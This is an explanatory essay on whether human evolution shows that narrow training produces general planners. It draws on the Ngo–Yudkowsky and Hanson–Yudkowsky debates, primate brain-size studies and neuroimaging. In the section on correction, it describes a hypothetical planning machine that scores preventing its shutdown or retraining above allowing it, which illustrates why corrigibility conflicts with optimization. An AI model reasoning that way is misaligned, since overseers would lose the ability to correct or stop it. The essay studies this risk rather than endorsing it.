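# Human evolution as evidence that narrow training produces general planning

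## The argument from human evolution to planning machines

The human brain has a visual cortex, a region at the back of the head that does much of the processing needed for sight. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a primer for readers of the web forum LessWrong, explains that a person who loses this region goes blind even with healthy eyes. The brain has no such region for designing cars, yet humans design them. In a written dialogue in September 2021, two AI researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued over what facts like this imply for machines.

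Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks human evolution is evidence that narrow training can produce general planning. Natural selection, which has no foresight, made human ancestors better at a few practical tasks, such as making stone tools, finding food and dealing with one another. Their descendants prove theorems and have walked on the Moon. Training a machine to be very good at hard tasks might likewise produce a general planner, a system that works out how to bring about outcomes, including in domains where nobody trained it. AI researchers care whether this inference holds because such a planner would have a reason to resist people who wanted to switch it off or change it.

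### Basic terms

*Natural selection* is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common over generations, without the organisms having to understand it. Suppose one hare in a hundred has a white winter coat, and white hares leave 10 percent more surviving young because foxes miss them in the snow. If young hares inherit their parent's colour, white hares make up half the population after about 48 generations.

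*Gradient descent* trains neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces error or raises reward. For example, a network might have a single parameter *w*, by which it multiplies its input. If the right answer for an input of 2 is 6, a network with *w* = 1 gives the wrong answer, 2. The squared error, (2*w* − 6)², is then 16, and its slope is −16, so raising *w* lowers the error. Raising *w* by 0.05 times the size of the slope brings it to 1.8, the next step brings it to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Large language models are trained in the same way, with billions of parameters adjusted at once.

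*Planning* means choosing actions by using a model of the world to predict their outcomes and comparing those outcomes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, illustrate this in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorizes the turns to the hardware store, then to the grocery store, then to her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive to an address she has never visited or find a way around rush-hour traffic.

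Beth's map is a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts what will happen, including the results of different actions. Her driving is also *goal-directed*, meaning that it changes if she stops valuing the outcome or if the action stops producing it. If the hardware store runs out of nails, she goes somewhere else for them.

A planner picks the action *a* that maximizes *V*(*M*(*a*)), where *M* predicts the result of an action and *V* scores results. Yudkowsky described a similar structure to Ngo, as a search for inputs to a result function whose output goes to a scoring function. The structure is reusable because *M* and *V* can change independently. A new destination changes Beth's *V* but not her map, so she has nothing to relearn.

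*Generalization* is performance on tasks or situations that were not in the training. For example, a network trained only to multiply plain numbers has generalized a little if it can then give the area of a field 27 metres by 18. *Narrow training* is selection or training on a set of tasks that is small compared with the set the resulting system can later do.

The argument from human evolution requires a single system that both plans and generalizes, and a system can do one without the other. IBM's chess program Deep Blue planned, in the sense that it compared the predicted results of its moves, but it couldn't play checkers. An image classifier that recognizes a dog it has never seen before generalizes without planning.

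### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky has mostly taught the argument through examples. He told Ngo that a proper grasp of it probably takes homework exercises, and that he hadn't worked out what the exercises should be. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors on a limited set of tasks.
2. The result was a planner whose ability reaches far beyond those tasks.
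3. The reason is that planning is an efficient solution to hard, varied tasks, so a blind optimizer (a process that improves performance without foresight) finds it.
4. Training AI for competence is like natural selection in the respects that matter.

*Conclusion:* training AI for competence will also produce general, goal-directed planning.

Few people dispute that humans do many things their ancestors never did. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on *general intelligence* treats this variety of achievement, across domains where humans have no instincts to guide them, as what a theory of general intelligence has to explain. Its relevance to AI depends on the explanation. If human achievements come mostly from planning, and any strong optimizer tends to find planning, then the human case bears directly on AI. If they come mostly from something else, such as knowledge that cultures accumulate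 over generations, then someone could accept the same history and still reject the conclusion that narrow training will produce general planning in machines.

To explain why a blind optimizer would find planning, Yudkowsky asked Ngo why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. His answer was that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. A rulebook that reliably got its owner fed would need a separate entry for every situation where the right action differs. The entries multiply quickly, since thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether the river is high or whether there are tracks on the bank, combine into more than a billion situations. A planner can get by with knowledge of how each feature affects the result and a way to search through actions, as long as the features don't interact too much.

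The argument depends on planning being more efficient than memorizing. But when tasks are few and stable, the memorized list is more efficient, and Alice gets to the office before Beth. The words "hard, varied" in the third premise are therefore important, because the argument predicts planners only where the training is too varied for memorized responses to keep up.

### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts along with a second debate, held live in 2011. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.) The official question was whether a single AI could get so far ahead that it overtook the rest of the world, but much of the disagreement was about whether minds owe their power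 to a few general mechanisms or to many specific ones.

In a post of 23 November 2008, Yudkowsky imagined two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of the first hominids and have never seen intelligence at work. The Skeptic suggests that the hominids' convoluted new brains may be "only good for chipping handaxes in a hurry". The Believer expects more of them because brains can abstract. A brain can look at a few designs and infer something about all the ones it hasn't tried, while natural selection tests how good a design is only by building it and seeing what survives.

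The Skeptic's guess would have looked sound for a very long time, because tools stayed much the same while brains grew. Handaxes are symmetrical stone tools, the oldest of which are almost two million years old. According to the University of Southampton's *Handaxe* page, they persisted for over a million and a half years while the brains of human ancestors were expanding rapidly.

Hanson thought a mind's power came from its content. On 6 December 2008 he wrote that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He argued that cells, ecosystems and economies need an enormous stock of particular contents as well as good structure. He defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common-sense knowledge for machines by hand. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby gets raw data. Hanson answered that it does, but that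 its genes also encode what sorts of pattern to expect, and that its parents direct its attention and tell it a great deal. He said a machine would have to inherit big chunks of what humans already know.

At the 2011 rematch, Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is powerful because of how much is in it, and doubted that a better-planned city in the desert could compete. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas as human brains, and that the five million years since the two lineages split left no time for major new machinery to evolve (*Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*). Chimpanzees have some skills that humans lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but there is no branch of science in which a mostly similar architecture and more relevant content let them outperform humans. To Yudkowsky, this suggested that a modest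 change in architecture gave humans access to every field at once. He conceded that "we're trying to reason from one sample".

Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, replied that the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture, and that this needed no big change in the brain. He added that chimpanzees can't hold even simple jobs because most animals, including those clever enough to understand orders, refuse to take them. His view had softened little by AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he describes intelligence as many tools, none of them fully general, with most of the value in the more specific ones.

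Later AI systems are evidence against part of this. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed to a program that played Go far above human level with a simpler architecture than people had thought necessary. He later told Ngo that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains that didn't generalize, and that he had offered Hanson humans' lack of a car-design cortex as a hint to the contrary. He said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler architecture and generalized more than even he had been arguing for. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the two men's predictions, also finds that modern systems don't need Cyc's hand-coded knowledge.

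That counts against Hanson, though on a narrower point than it seems. GPT-3 got its abilities from *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of mostly human text. It inherited much of what humans know, as Hanson had said a machine must, but nobody had to write that knowledge out in logical form. GPT-3 is also evidence about generalization far more than about planning, since Yudkowsky and Ngo both considered it barely an agent.

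### The dialogue with Ngo

Ngo started from that last fact. His opening position in 2021 was that a system can be good at understanding the world without being equally good at acting on it. He expected that systems that learn mainly by making predictions would by default lack much of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals. People might therefore build AIs that understand far more than humans do but are much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods.

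Ngo had evolutionary reasons for this view. Human ancestors had to spend their days surviving, not solving mathematics problems. Emotions and reward signals from that past drive the human pursuit of goals, and he thought a mind without them might be much safer and not much worse at recognizing patterns. Natural selection had also done a lot to make brains good at gaining power over others but very little to make them good at science. An AI with Einstein's ability at science should therefore be easier to build than one with equal ability at taking over the world. Ngo's test case was a machine that learns to prove theorems, perhaps by solving problems that a second system sets for it. He expected that it could become far better at this than any human without having goals about the real world.

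Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what proving theorems requires will think it is more separate from other abilities than it is. He argued that humans do mathematics by reusing whatever abilities they once used to reason about chipped handaxes and other humans. If Ngo knew what those abilities were, Yudkowsky said, he would find it more plausible that skill at proving theorems could carry back over to reasoning about handaxes and manipulating people. Yudkowsky added that human mathematics is already full of goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.

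He compared this to trying to build a system that is very good at driving red cars but has no capacity to drive blue ones. Nobody can do this, he argued, because the two problems have so much in common that whatever gradient descent finds for red cars will be very close to what blue cars need, "whether you like it or not". An engineer could try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but the ability would still be there, or one small change away.

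The paint comparison illustrates Yudkowsky's view more than it supports it. He and Ngo disagreed about whether the differences between proving a theorem and running a company matter as little as paint does to steering. Ngo thought the two differ in substance, because a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and coherence over months, while mathematics depends much more on recognizing patterns. He also argued that people who don't know how human abilities work tend to lump them together, a bias opposite to the one Yudkowsky had described. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain areas behind them would assume that any mind able to see must also be able to hear.

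They also differed over whether agency comes in degrees. Ngo thought a system could have a little of the ability to reason about causes and effects in pursuit of a goal, with the amount depending on its training. He imagined an AI that runs experiments expertly for hours or days but forgets what it is doing if it runs for a month, because nobody trained it to keep track for that long. Yudkowsky mentioned TransformerXL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but worked on about 4,000. Ngo said this tenfold increase didn't surprise him, and Yudkowsky said that after seeing it, he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold increase.

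On some points, Yudkowsky and Ngo were closer than their examples suggest. Yudkowsky accepted that humans became more agentic because genetic inheritance is narrow and each child has to learn about the world afresh. He also thought that a superhuman prover of formal theorems with no broader agency was plausible. When Ngo summarized his view as a deep connection between intellectual problems and taking over the world, Yudkowsky replied that intellectual problems aren't special and that chipping handaxes has the same connection by default, "if you happen to learn how to chip handaxes in a very general way". That condition is compatible with much of Ngo's view, since someone who learns to chip handaxes the way Alice learned her routes gains nothing that carries over to other tasks. Much therefore depends on which kind of learning a given sort of training produces.

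By 2025 the argument had reached a general audience. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* introduces it with a falcon that dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale that dives miles below the sea. Humans have flown faster and gone deeper than either in vehicles they designed, although their ancient ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. The supplement acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and the page offers no way to measure it. A companion page, *Learning to Want*, extends the argument from ability to goals by claiming that an AI that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things. "Want" here means only that the AI reliably steers toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

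### Two other arguments from the same history

Writers on AI risk use human evolution for at least two other purposes, and the arguments often travel together.

One dispute concerns which goals a trained system ends up with. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet people use contraception and few try to maximize their number of descendants. Ngo suggested that training could make obedience about as strong in an AI as the survival instinct is in humans. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximize genetic fitness, which hardly exists. Ngo answered that human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them pursue it. Yudkowsky allowed that gradient descent works very differently from selection on genes, but held that optimizing hard for one thing tends to instil goals that correlate with it instead.

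The other concerns speed. At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky expected one AI project to cross a threshold of intelligence much as chimpanzees crossed one and became humans. He admitted that this picture was biologically inaccurate. He compared the threshold to dialling a telephone number, where a caller who gets 90 percent of the digits right still doesn't reach the person.

The argument about planning is independent of the arguments about sudden jumps in ability and about unintended goals. A machine could become a general planner gradually, and it could plan toward exactly the goal its trainers had in mind. A moth that circles a lamp is following a response that selection favoured for other reasons, but it doesn't plan. Evidence that humans ignore genetic fitness is therefore not evidence that narrow training produces planners, and a smooth rise in AI ability wouldn't count against that claim.

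### Why the conclusion matters for correction

Suppose a planning machine's *V* counts the theorems it will have proved by December. It predicts 100 if it runs all year and 40 if its operators switch it off in May. Any action that keeps it running and takes little effort away from proving theorems then scores higher than allowing the shutdown, so the machine would choose such an action even without a fear of death. Being retrained to write poetry would score even lower than being shut down. The natural repair is to give shutdown its own score, but the machine still does better by preventing shutdown if that score is below 100, and by getting someone to press the button if it is above 100. Yudkowsky told Ngo that walking people through repeated attempts to design around this problem might be the only way to show them why *corrigibility*, meaning the acceptance of correction, conflicts with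 the tendencies of things that are good at optimizing.

This requires that *M*, the machine's model of the world, contain the operators and the switch. A program that searches through strings of symbols for a proof makes no predictions about either, however well it searches. Yudkowsky therefore distinguished two worries. An AI might need a model of itself to do science at all, or training might produce one because it helped slightly with the task. Ngo doubted the second. He said that self-modelling is built deep into nearly every organism, but he thought it would be very hard for an AI to acquire it by accident, without significant pressure in that direction.

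## What ancestral humans were selected for, and how far their abilities reach

Human ancestors faced many selection pressures, and what their history implies for machines depends partly on which ones shaped the human brain. The argument's first two premises are that the ancestral tasks were limited and that humans can plan for far more than those tasks.

### What "narrow" means

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, largely by instinct. A human can look at both and imagine an enormous dam strengthened by a honeycomb structure, even though human ancestors were never selected for their ability to build dams. Because of examples like this, human evolution can naturally be described as narrow training, but "narrow" could mean that selection had one criterion of success, that it covered few kinds of task, or that its tasks were very different from what humans later achieved.

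Selection had one criterion, the number of surviving offspring, but for a forager that number depended on many tasks, including finding water, avoiding snakes and staying on good terms with the neighbours.

The first premise, that human ancestors were selected for a narrow set of tasks, is easy to attack. Foragers follow tracks, dig up roots, keep fires going, judge whom to trust and bring up children, and human ancestors did these things in forests, deserts and cold grasslands. A machine trained on all of these tasks would not be called a narrow system.

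The objection is fair, but it does not defeat the argument, which concludes that training can produce a planner whose abilities extend to tasks unlike the ones it trained on. That conclusion requires the later achievements to differ from the training, and none of the ancestral tasks, however many there were, resembled designing a rocket. A varied ancestral life even helps to explain why planners evolved, as the third premise predicts.

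Whether human evolution is a good precedent for a particular AI depends partly on how varied the pressures that shaped the human brain were. If human ancestors became planners because they kept facing new kinds of problems, they are a good precedent for an AI that trains on programming, negotiation and scientific research together. They are a worse one for Ngo's theorem prover, which trains only on formal statements.

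### Theories of the large human brain

The australopiths, upright-walking apes from early in the human lineage, had brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Brain size then tripled over about four million years. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's resting energy in adults and about 66 percent at its peak in childhood, according to *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022). Larger brains presumably brought some benefit that made up for this energy use. But the expansion happened in a single lineage, and nobody can repeat it as an experiment, as *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out.

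Some theories explain the expansion of the human brain by social life. In 1992 the psychologist Robin Dunbar proposed what became the *social brain hypothesis*, according to which animals in large, complicated groups need large brains to manage their relationships. Competition could strengthen the effect. If slightly more cunning individuals outwit the others, the others come under pressure to become more cunning too, and the standard keeps rising.

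Ecological theories start from food instead. Fruit ripens in scattered places at different times, and some of it has a tough skin, so an animal that lives on fruit has more to remember and work out than one that lives on leaves.

Climate may also have mattered. The anthropologist Rick Potts argued that when ancestral climates fluctuated, flexible behaviour did better than habits suited to one set of conditions. Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, compared fossils from the last million years with reconstructed climates. Temperature was a major predictor of body size, while brain size correlated with other variables. Such correlations are hard to interpret because, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note, brains might have grown for some other reason and then allowed ancestral humans to live in more variable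 environments.

Other researchers combine several of these pressures in the idea of a *cognitive niche*. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution*, which reviews the idea, describes the niche as a way of life in which a species adapts to a wide range of environments mainly by thinking. On this view, selection favoured the ability to improvise because the benefits of the many solutions it produced outweighed its disadvantages.

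Ngo's theorem prover looks a little less safe if human planning evolved mainly through foraging, because that would mean planning can develop from problems that have no opponent. If it evolved mainly through social competition, then humans became planners by outwitting other planners, which a machine that proves theorems never has to do.

### Fruit-eaters and large groups

Researchers usually test these theories by comparing living primates. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140 species. It adjusted for body size, since large animals have large brains, and for how closely the species are related. The second adjustment matters because ten species that inherited a small brain from one ancestor aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. The paper measured social life by group size, mating system, and whether animals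 live alone, in pairs or in larger groups.

Diet predicted brain size in primates, but the social measures did not. KPBS (2017), a public broadcaster, reported that fruit-eaters had about 25 percent more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body size. Spider monkeys and howler monkeys both live in South American rainforests in groups of about ten, but spider monkeys, which set out after sunrise to look for fruit, have bigger brains than howlers, which sit and eat leaves.

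In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien writes that the social brain hypothesis had convinced her as an undergraduate. She later noticed that one earlier study had found the largest brains in monogamous species and another had found them in species where both sexes have several mates, yet both were presented as support for the hypothesis.

Dunbar wasn't persuaded by DeCasien's team. He told Smithsonian Magazine, for *What Really Made Primate Brains So Big*, that diet and social life are complementary explanations. He said the team was in effect claiming that better diets drove the evolution of large brains so as to allow better diets. He also thought they should have measured the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is heavily involved in reasoning, rather than the whole brain.

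Measuring the neocortex instead of the whole brain changes which traits predict brain size in primates. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) tested every combination of six common predictors on 40 species. For whole-brain size, the share of fruit in the diet was statistically significant in 26 of the 32 models that included it, while the number of females in a group was significant in only 4. For neocortex size, the number of females was significant in all 32 models and fruit in none.

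Wartel and colleagues also reran DeCasien's analysis. Her result for fruit was no longer significant when they updated the data on the predictors, and group size became significant when they used a different set of brain measurements. They then recalculated "Dunbar's number", the limit of about 150 that Dunbar derived for human groups, and got 22, with a 95 percent prediction interval from almost zero to about 310 million. They concluded that there are not yet good grounds for naming a main cause of primate brain evolution. Body size alone accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in brain size between species, which leaves less than 10 percent for the theories to explain.

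Larger analyses since then have mostly found that both diet and social life play a role in brain size. Grabowski and colleagues studied 128 species with a method that allows for brains taking millions of years to adapt to a new way of life. Diet and social life together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Brains seemed to have shrunk in lineages that took up leaf-eating, perhaps because a large gut uses energy that the brain would otherwise get. This differs from the explanation that searching for fruit made primates clever. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social life is associated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, whereas diet is associated with brain size relative to the body. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara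 (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that diet was the more consistent predictor in primates, but also found some support for social life.

Whole-brain size is a crude measure of planning, so the most relevant comparison may be between species' sizes for two regions at the front of the brain that support planning and self-control. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* uses the distance a species travels each day as a proxy for the difficulty of foraging, and population density as a proxy for the difficulty of social life. Distance correlated with the size of both regions. Density had about as strong a relationship as distance with the size of the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, but had no significant effect on the other region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. If planning has an evolutionary source in primates, foraging seems to be a large part of it, and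 competition with other animals isn't the whole explanation.

### A simulated human lineage

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) tries to infer what happened in the human line of apes, which comparisons between living monkeys can't show. It simulates the growth of a human female who divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain acquires skills that bring in energy, which she can use for further growth or for offspring. If a way of dividing energy leads to more offspring, it spreads through the simulated population. The figures for how much energy the brain and body use came mainly from measurements of real people.

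The simulated females get their energy by meeting four kinds of challenge. A female can face nature alone, face it with a partner, compete against another individual, or join a partner in competing against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner tried every mix of the four to find the one that best produced brains and bodies of human size, about 1.3 kilograms and 51 kilograms. That mix was 60 percent challenges against nature alone, 30 percent against nature with a partner, 10 percent competition between pairs, and about zero competition between individuals.

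These percentages are the settings at which the model best matches human bodies. They don't record how our ancestors spent their time or measure how much each kind of challenge contributed to brain size. In the model, only the challenges that a female faced alone made brains larger. Cooperation made them smaller, because she could rely on her partner's skills and develop fewer of her own. With 80 percent solitary challenges and 20 percent cooperative ones, the model produces a Neanderthal, whose brain was larger than a modern human's.

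The result for competition counts against the arms-race theory. In the simulation, rivals with large brains make energy so hard to get that growing a larger brain is no longer an advantage, and the females put their energy into early reproduction instead. Some of the arms races end with brains shrinking to almost nothing. If the model is right, individuals' struggle for power, which Ngo stressed, doesn't explain the size of the human brain, although it could still have affected what people use it for.

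Richard McElreath, an anthropologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, thought the method was a major advance but was more careful about the result. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) notes that some predictions are sensitive to details such as exactly how skill turns into reproductive success, and that the model leaves out culture. That is a large gap, because human-sized brains evolve in the model only if young individuals keep getting substantially better at obtaining food as they learn more, and González-Forero and Gardner themselves suggest that a pool of shared knowledge might make this possible.

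González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, later found that selection in the model never directly favours large brains. It favours ovarian follicles that are ready to release an egg. Brains grow as a by-product because, in a difficult environment where learning continues to bring benefits, the genetic changes that lead to more follicles also lead to bigger brains. He partly built this result into the model, since survival is the same at every age and fertility depends only on follicles, so nothing else could be under direct selection. The brain still obtains the energy that grows the follicles, so competence matters as much as it did before. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the by-product explanation relatively uncertain because it comes from a single model.

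A more serious limitation for the argument about AI is that the model treats skill as a quantity of information. Maintaining a kilogram of brain for a year takes 313 megajoules, and the model assigns half of that to skills. Storing a terabyte of skill for a year takes 50 megajoules, so an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms can support about four terabytes. But Alice, who memorized her routes, could fill four terabytes as easily as Beth, who studied the map. The simulation is evidence about what made a large brain worth its energy, but it can't show whether the brain used the space for planning or for a very long list of habits.

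### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, came to doubt that it could explain the human mind. He had spent years among indigenous peoples in the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago, and by 1870 he had concluded that their brains were hardly inferior to those of members of Europe's learned societies. Yet he thought their way of life required a brain only a little better than an ape's. Since natural selection has no foresight, Wallace couldn't see how it had given people the capacity for advanced mathematics thousands of years before anyone did any. He decided that some higher intelligence must have guided human evolution.

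Wallace thought human mental ability was too great for natural selection to have produced. Yudkowsky starts from much the same facts but concludes that natural selection produced more ability than it was rewarding. Whether foragers needed such brains is therefore important to the argument, because human evolution looks less like narrow training if they did.

Some biologists still think human intelligence goes far beyond the needs of life on the savannah. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* treats this excess as a reason to look to mate choice for an explanation. González-Forero and Gardner compare the four terabytes of foraging skill in their simulated lineage with a rough estimate of 600 terabytes for the storage capacity of the human neocortex. The gap seems to support the idea of spare capacity, but it is weak evidence because the four terabytes cover only skills for getting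 energy. A brain also has to recognize faces, understand speech and keep the body balanced.

*The Cognitive Niche* (2010), by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, argues that foragers need much more intelligence than apes have. Plants and animals can change their defences, such as thorns, poisons, speed and camouflage, only over many generations, while humans can invent a new attack within one lifetime. Humans set traps, drive herds together and remove toxins from plants, relying on intuitive theories of objects, forces, places, substances and other people's beliefs. Language makes this knowledge more valuable, because someone who knows how to make a trap can teach a friend in return for a favour and still have the knowledge.

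That explains why foragers reason, but not why they can learn calculus. Pinker also proposed that humans can take abilities that evolved for physical and social problems, apply them by metaphor to abstract subjects, and combine them. People speak of prices rising, which treats an amount as a height, and of one argument being stronger than another, which treats persuasiveness as physical strength. Similarly, a mathematician who pictures numbers as points along a line is using a sense of space that originally served for navigation.

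Pinker's answer both supports and weakens the argument about machines. He agrees with Yudkowsky that old abilities carried over to new subjects without further selection for those subjects. But on his account, ancestral life demanded a lot of learning about cause and effect, and natural selection already favored something like general reasoning about unfamiliar obstacles, which is closer to mathematics than chipping stone is. He also gave language and cooperation a large role, so the abilities he described don't belong entirely to individual planners.

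González-Forero's by-product result suggests another possible answer. Once simulated brains reach modern size, individuals with slightly smaller brains would leave more offspring, but smaller brains don't evolve because no available genetic change shrinks the brain without affecting other traits. A brain that evolved this way could be somewhat larger than its owner needed to solve the problems it faced. However, the excess in the model is slight, and extra brain tissue doesn't explain why people can use it for algebra.

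### Handaxes and theorems in the brain

Brain imaging can test part of Yudkowsky's claim that mathematics reuses older abilities. If the claim is right, doing mathematics should activate some of the brain regions used for those abilities.

*Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) reports brain scans of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics from other fields. During the scans, they listened to statements about advanced mathematics or general knowledge and judged whether each was true, false or meaningless. In the mathematicians, statements about algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated much the same network, with parts in the parietal lobes near the top and back of the head, the frontal lobes and the lower temporal lobes. This network barely overlapped with the language areas, but it did overlap with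 areas that respond to numbers and simple arithmetic in mathematicians and other people alike.

One part of the network is the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. According to *The brain-structural correlates of mathematical expertise*, researchers report it more often than any other region in studies of basic number tasks, including tasks without written numerals. The network also responds to things other than numbers. In *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, researchers played people patterns made from two sounds. More complex patterns produced more activity in areas used for calculation, although the patterns had no geometry. Thinking about a theorem on abstract spaces therefore seems to depend partly on brain areas that people also use for much simpler tasks involving quantity and order.

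The evidence on stone tools comes from modern volunteers. For *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking* (2015), Stout, Hecht and colleagues taught them two ancient techniques: Oldowan, which involves striking sharp flakes off a stone, and the later Acheulean, which involves shaping the whole stone into a handaxe. Then, in a brain scanner, the volunteers looked at half-finished tools and judged what a planned blow would do and whether it was a good idea. These judgments are close to prediction and evaluation, the two halves of planning.

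The judgments affected activity in the dorsal prefrontal cortex, an upper part of the frontal lobes, and the effect was larger in volunteers who more often judged correctly whether a blow was a good idea. Those volunteers also made better handaxes, but they were no better at striking Oldowan flakes. If this holds for ancestral toolmakers, planning helped them make handaxes, but they could make the two-million-year-old flakes well enough without it. "Toolmaking" is then too broad a name for what was selected, because only some toolmaking would have favoured planners.

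The two sets of findings overlap somewhat. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* reports that Oldowan toolmaking relies largely on the posterior parietal cortex, which contains the intraparietal sulcus. But the same region can do different work for different tasks. Scans show where the brain is active at a scale of millimetres, and each cubic millimetre contains many thousands of neurons. None of these experiments compared the same people shaping a handaxe and proving a theorem, and none showed that both tasks use the same computation.

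The brains scanned also belong to living people. *From fossils to mind* points out that nobody knows what patterns of brain activity accompanied handaxe-making in *Homo erectus*, the extinct species that made many of the handaxes. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* describes experiments by Erin Hecht and colleagues in which volunteers' brains changed structurally as they learned to make tools. A scan of a skilled toolmaker may therefore show the effects of months of practice as well as what the brain was like beforehand. *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making* accepts that complex tools placed heavier demands on control and working memory, but adds that it has been unclear how those demands led to evolutionary change.

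Brain imaging supports the claim that mathematics reuses older abilities, but it gives much less support to the idea that those abilities form one general planner. Circuits for quantity, space and sequence are fairly specific tools. All of Amalric and Dehaene's findings are consistent with Hanson's description of intelligence as a large collection of tools.

### How general humans are

Some researchers reject the second premise and think the wide reach of human ability is an illusion. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that humans are specialists who are good at what mattered for survival and very bad at most other things. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, co-wrote the paper.

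Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest player of all time. Carlsen can't beat a good chess program, and writing one that plays far better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. The researchers conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest. Walking across a room, by contrast, seems easy to humans but has been very hard for machines. People assume that what they find easy is simple, but it may be a difficult task that evolution equipped them for. Goldfeder and colleagues think the same bias affects how people judge their own range, writing that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

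In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, publicly disputed LeCun's position, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment that a computer could simulate, which humans plainly can't do. But Hassabis held that the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation. He argued that with enough time, memory and data, the brain could learn anything computable.

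Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans never have enough time or memory, and that under real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is correct, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a rule gives a yes or a no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no features. A complete table of the answers has about 10<sup>18</sup> entries, more than two hundred times what would fit into the neocortex's estimated 600 terabytes. A human brain therefore couldn't store even one such rule if the rule had no pattern.

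The qualification about patterns weakens the objection. Nearly all of those rules are patternless, and a learner could master them only by memorizing the table. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method is best for every possible problem, but this result also depends on counting problems with no structure. The problems that people and machines meet, such as predicting where a stone will land or finding out why an engine won't start, have a great deal of structure, and methods that exploit it can work across many of them. A learner can therefore fail at almost all conceivable problems and still be able to learn a very wide range of the ones that arise.

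Carlsen is also an awkward example for Goldfeder and colleagues, who say that humans adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address. No human ancestor played chess, and Carlsen had to learn it. If chess falls inside that range, the range is so wide that it rules out very little. If chess falls outside it, humans can learn to beat every other animal and most early computers at something evolution never prepared them for. Either way, chess shows that human ability extends well beyond foraging, though not to the best possible play.

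There are better examples of blind spots. Humans can't find their way by echolocation as bats do, or look at a protein's chemical sequence and see how the molecule will fold. But people built sonar and AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, so what these examples show depends on whether tools count. LeCun and his co-authors are mostly judging the unaided brain. The falcon and whale examples in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treat what aircraft and submarines can do as human abilities. Counting tools is more relevant to AI risk, since a machine that could design a tool for a task wouldn't need to be good at the task itself.

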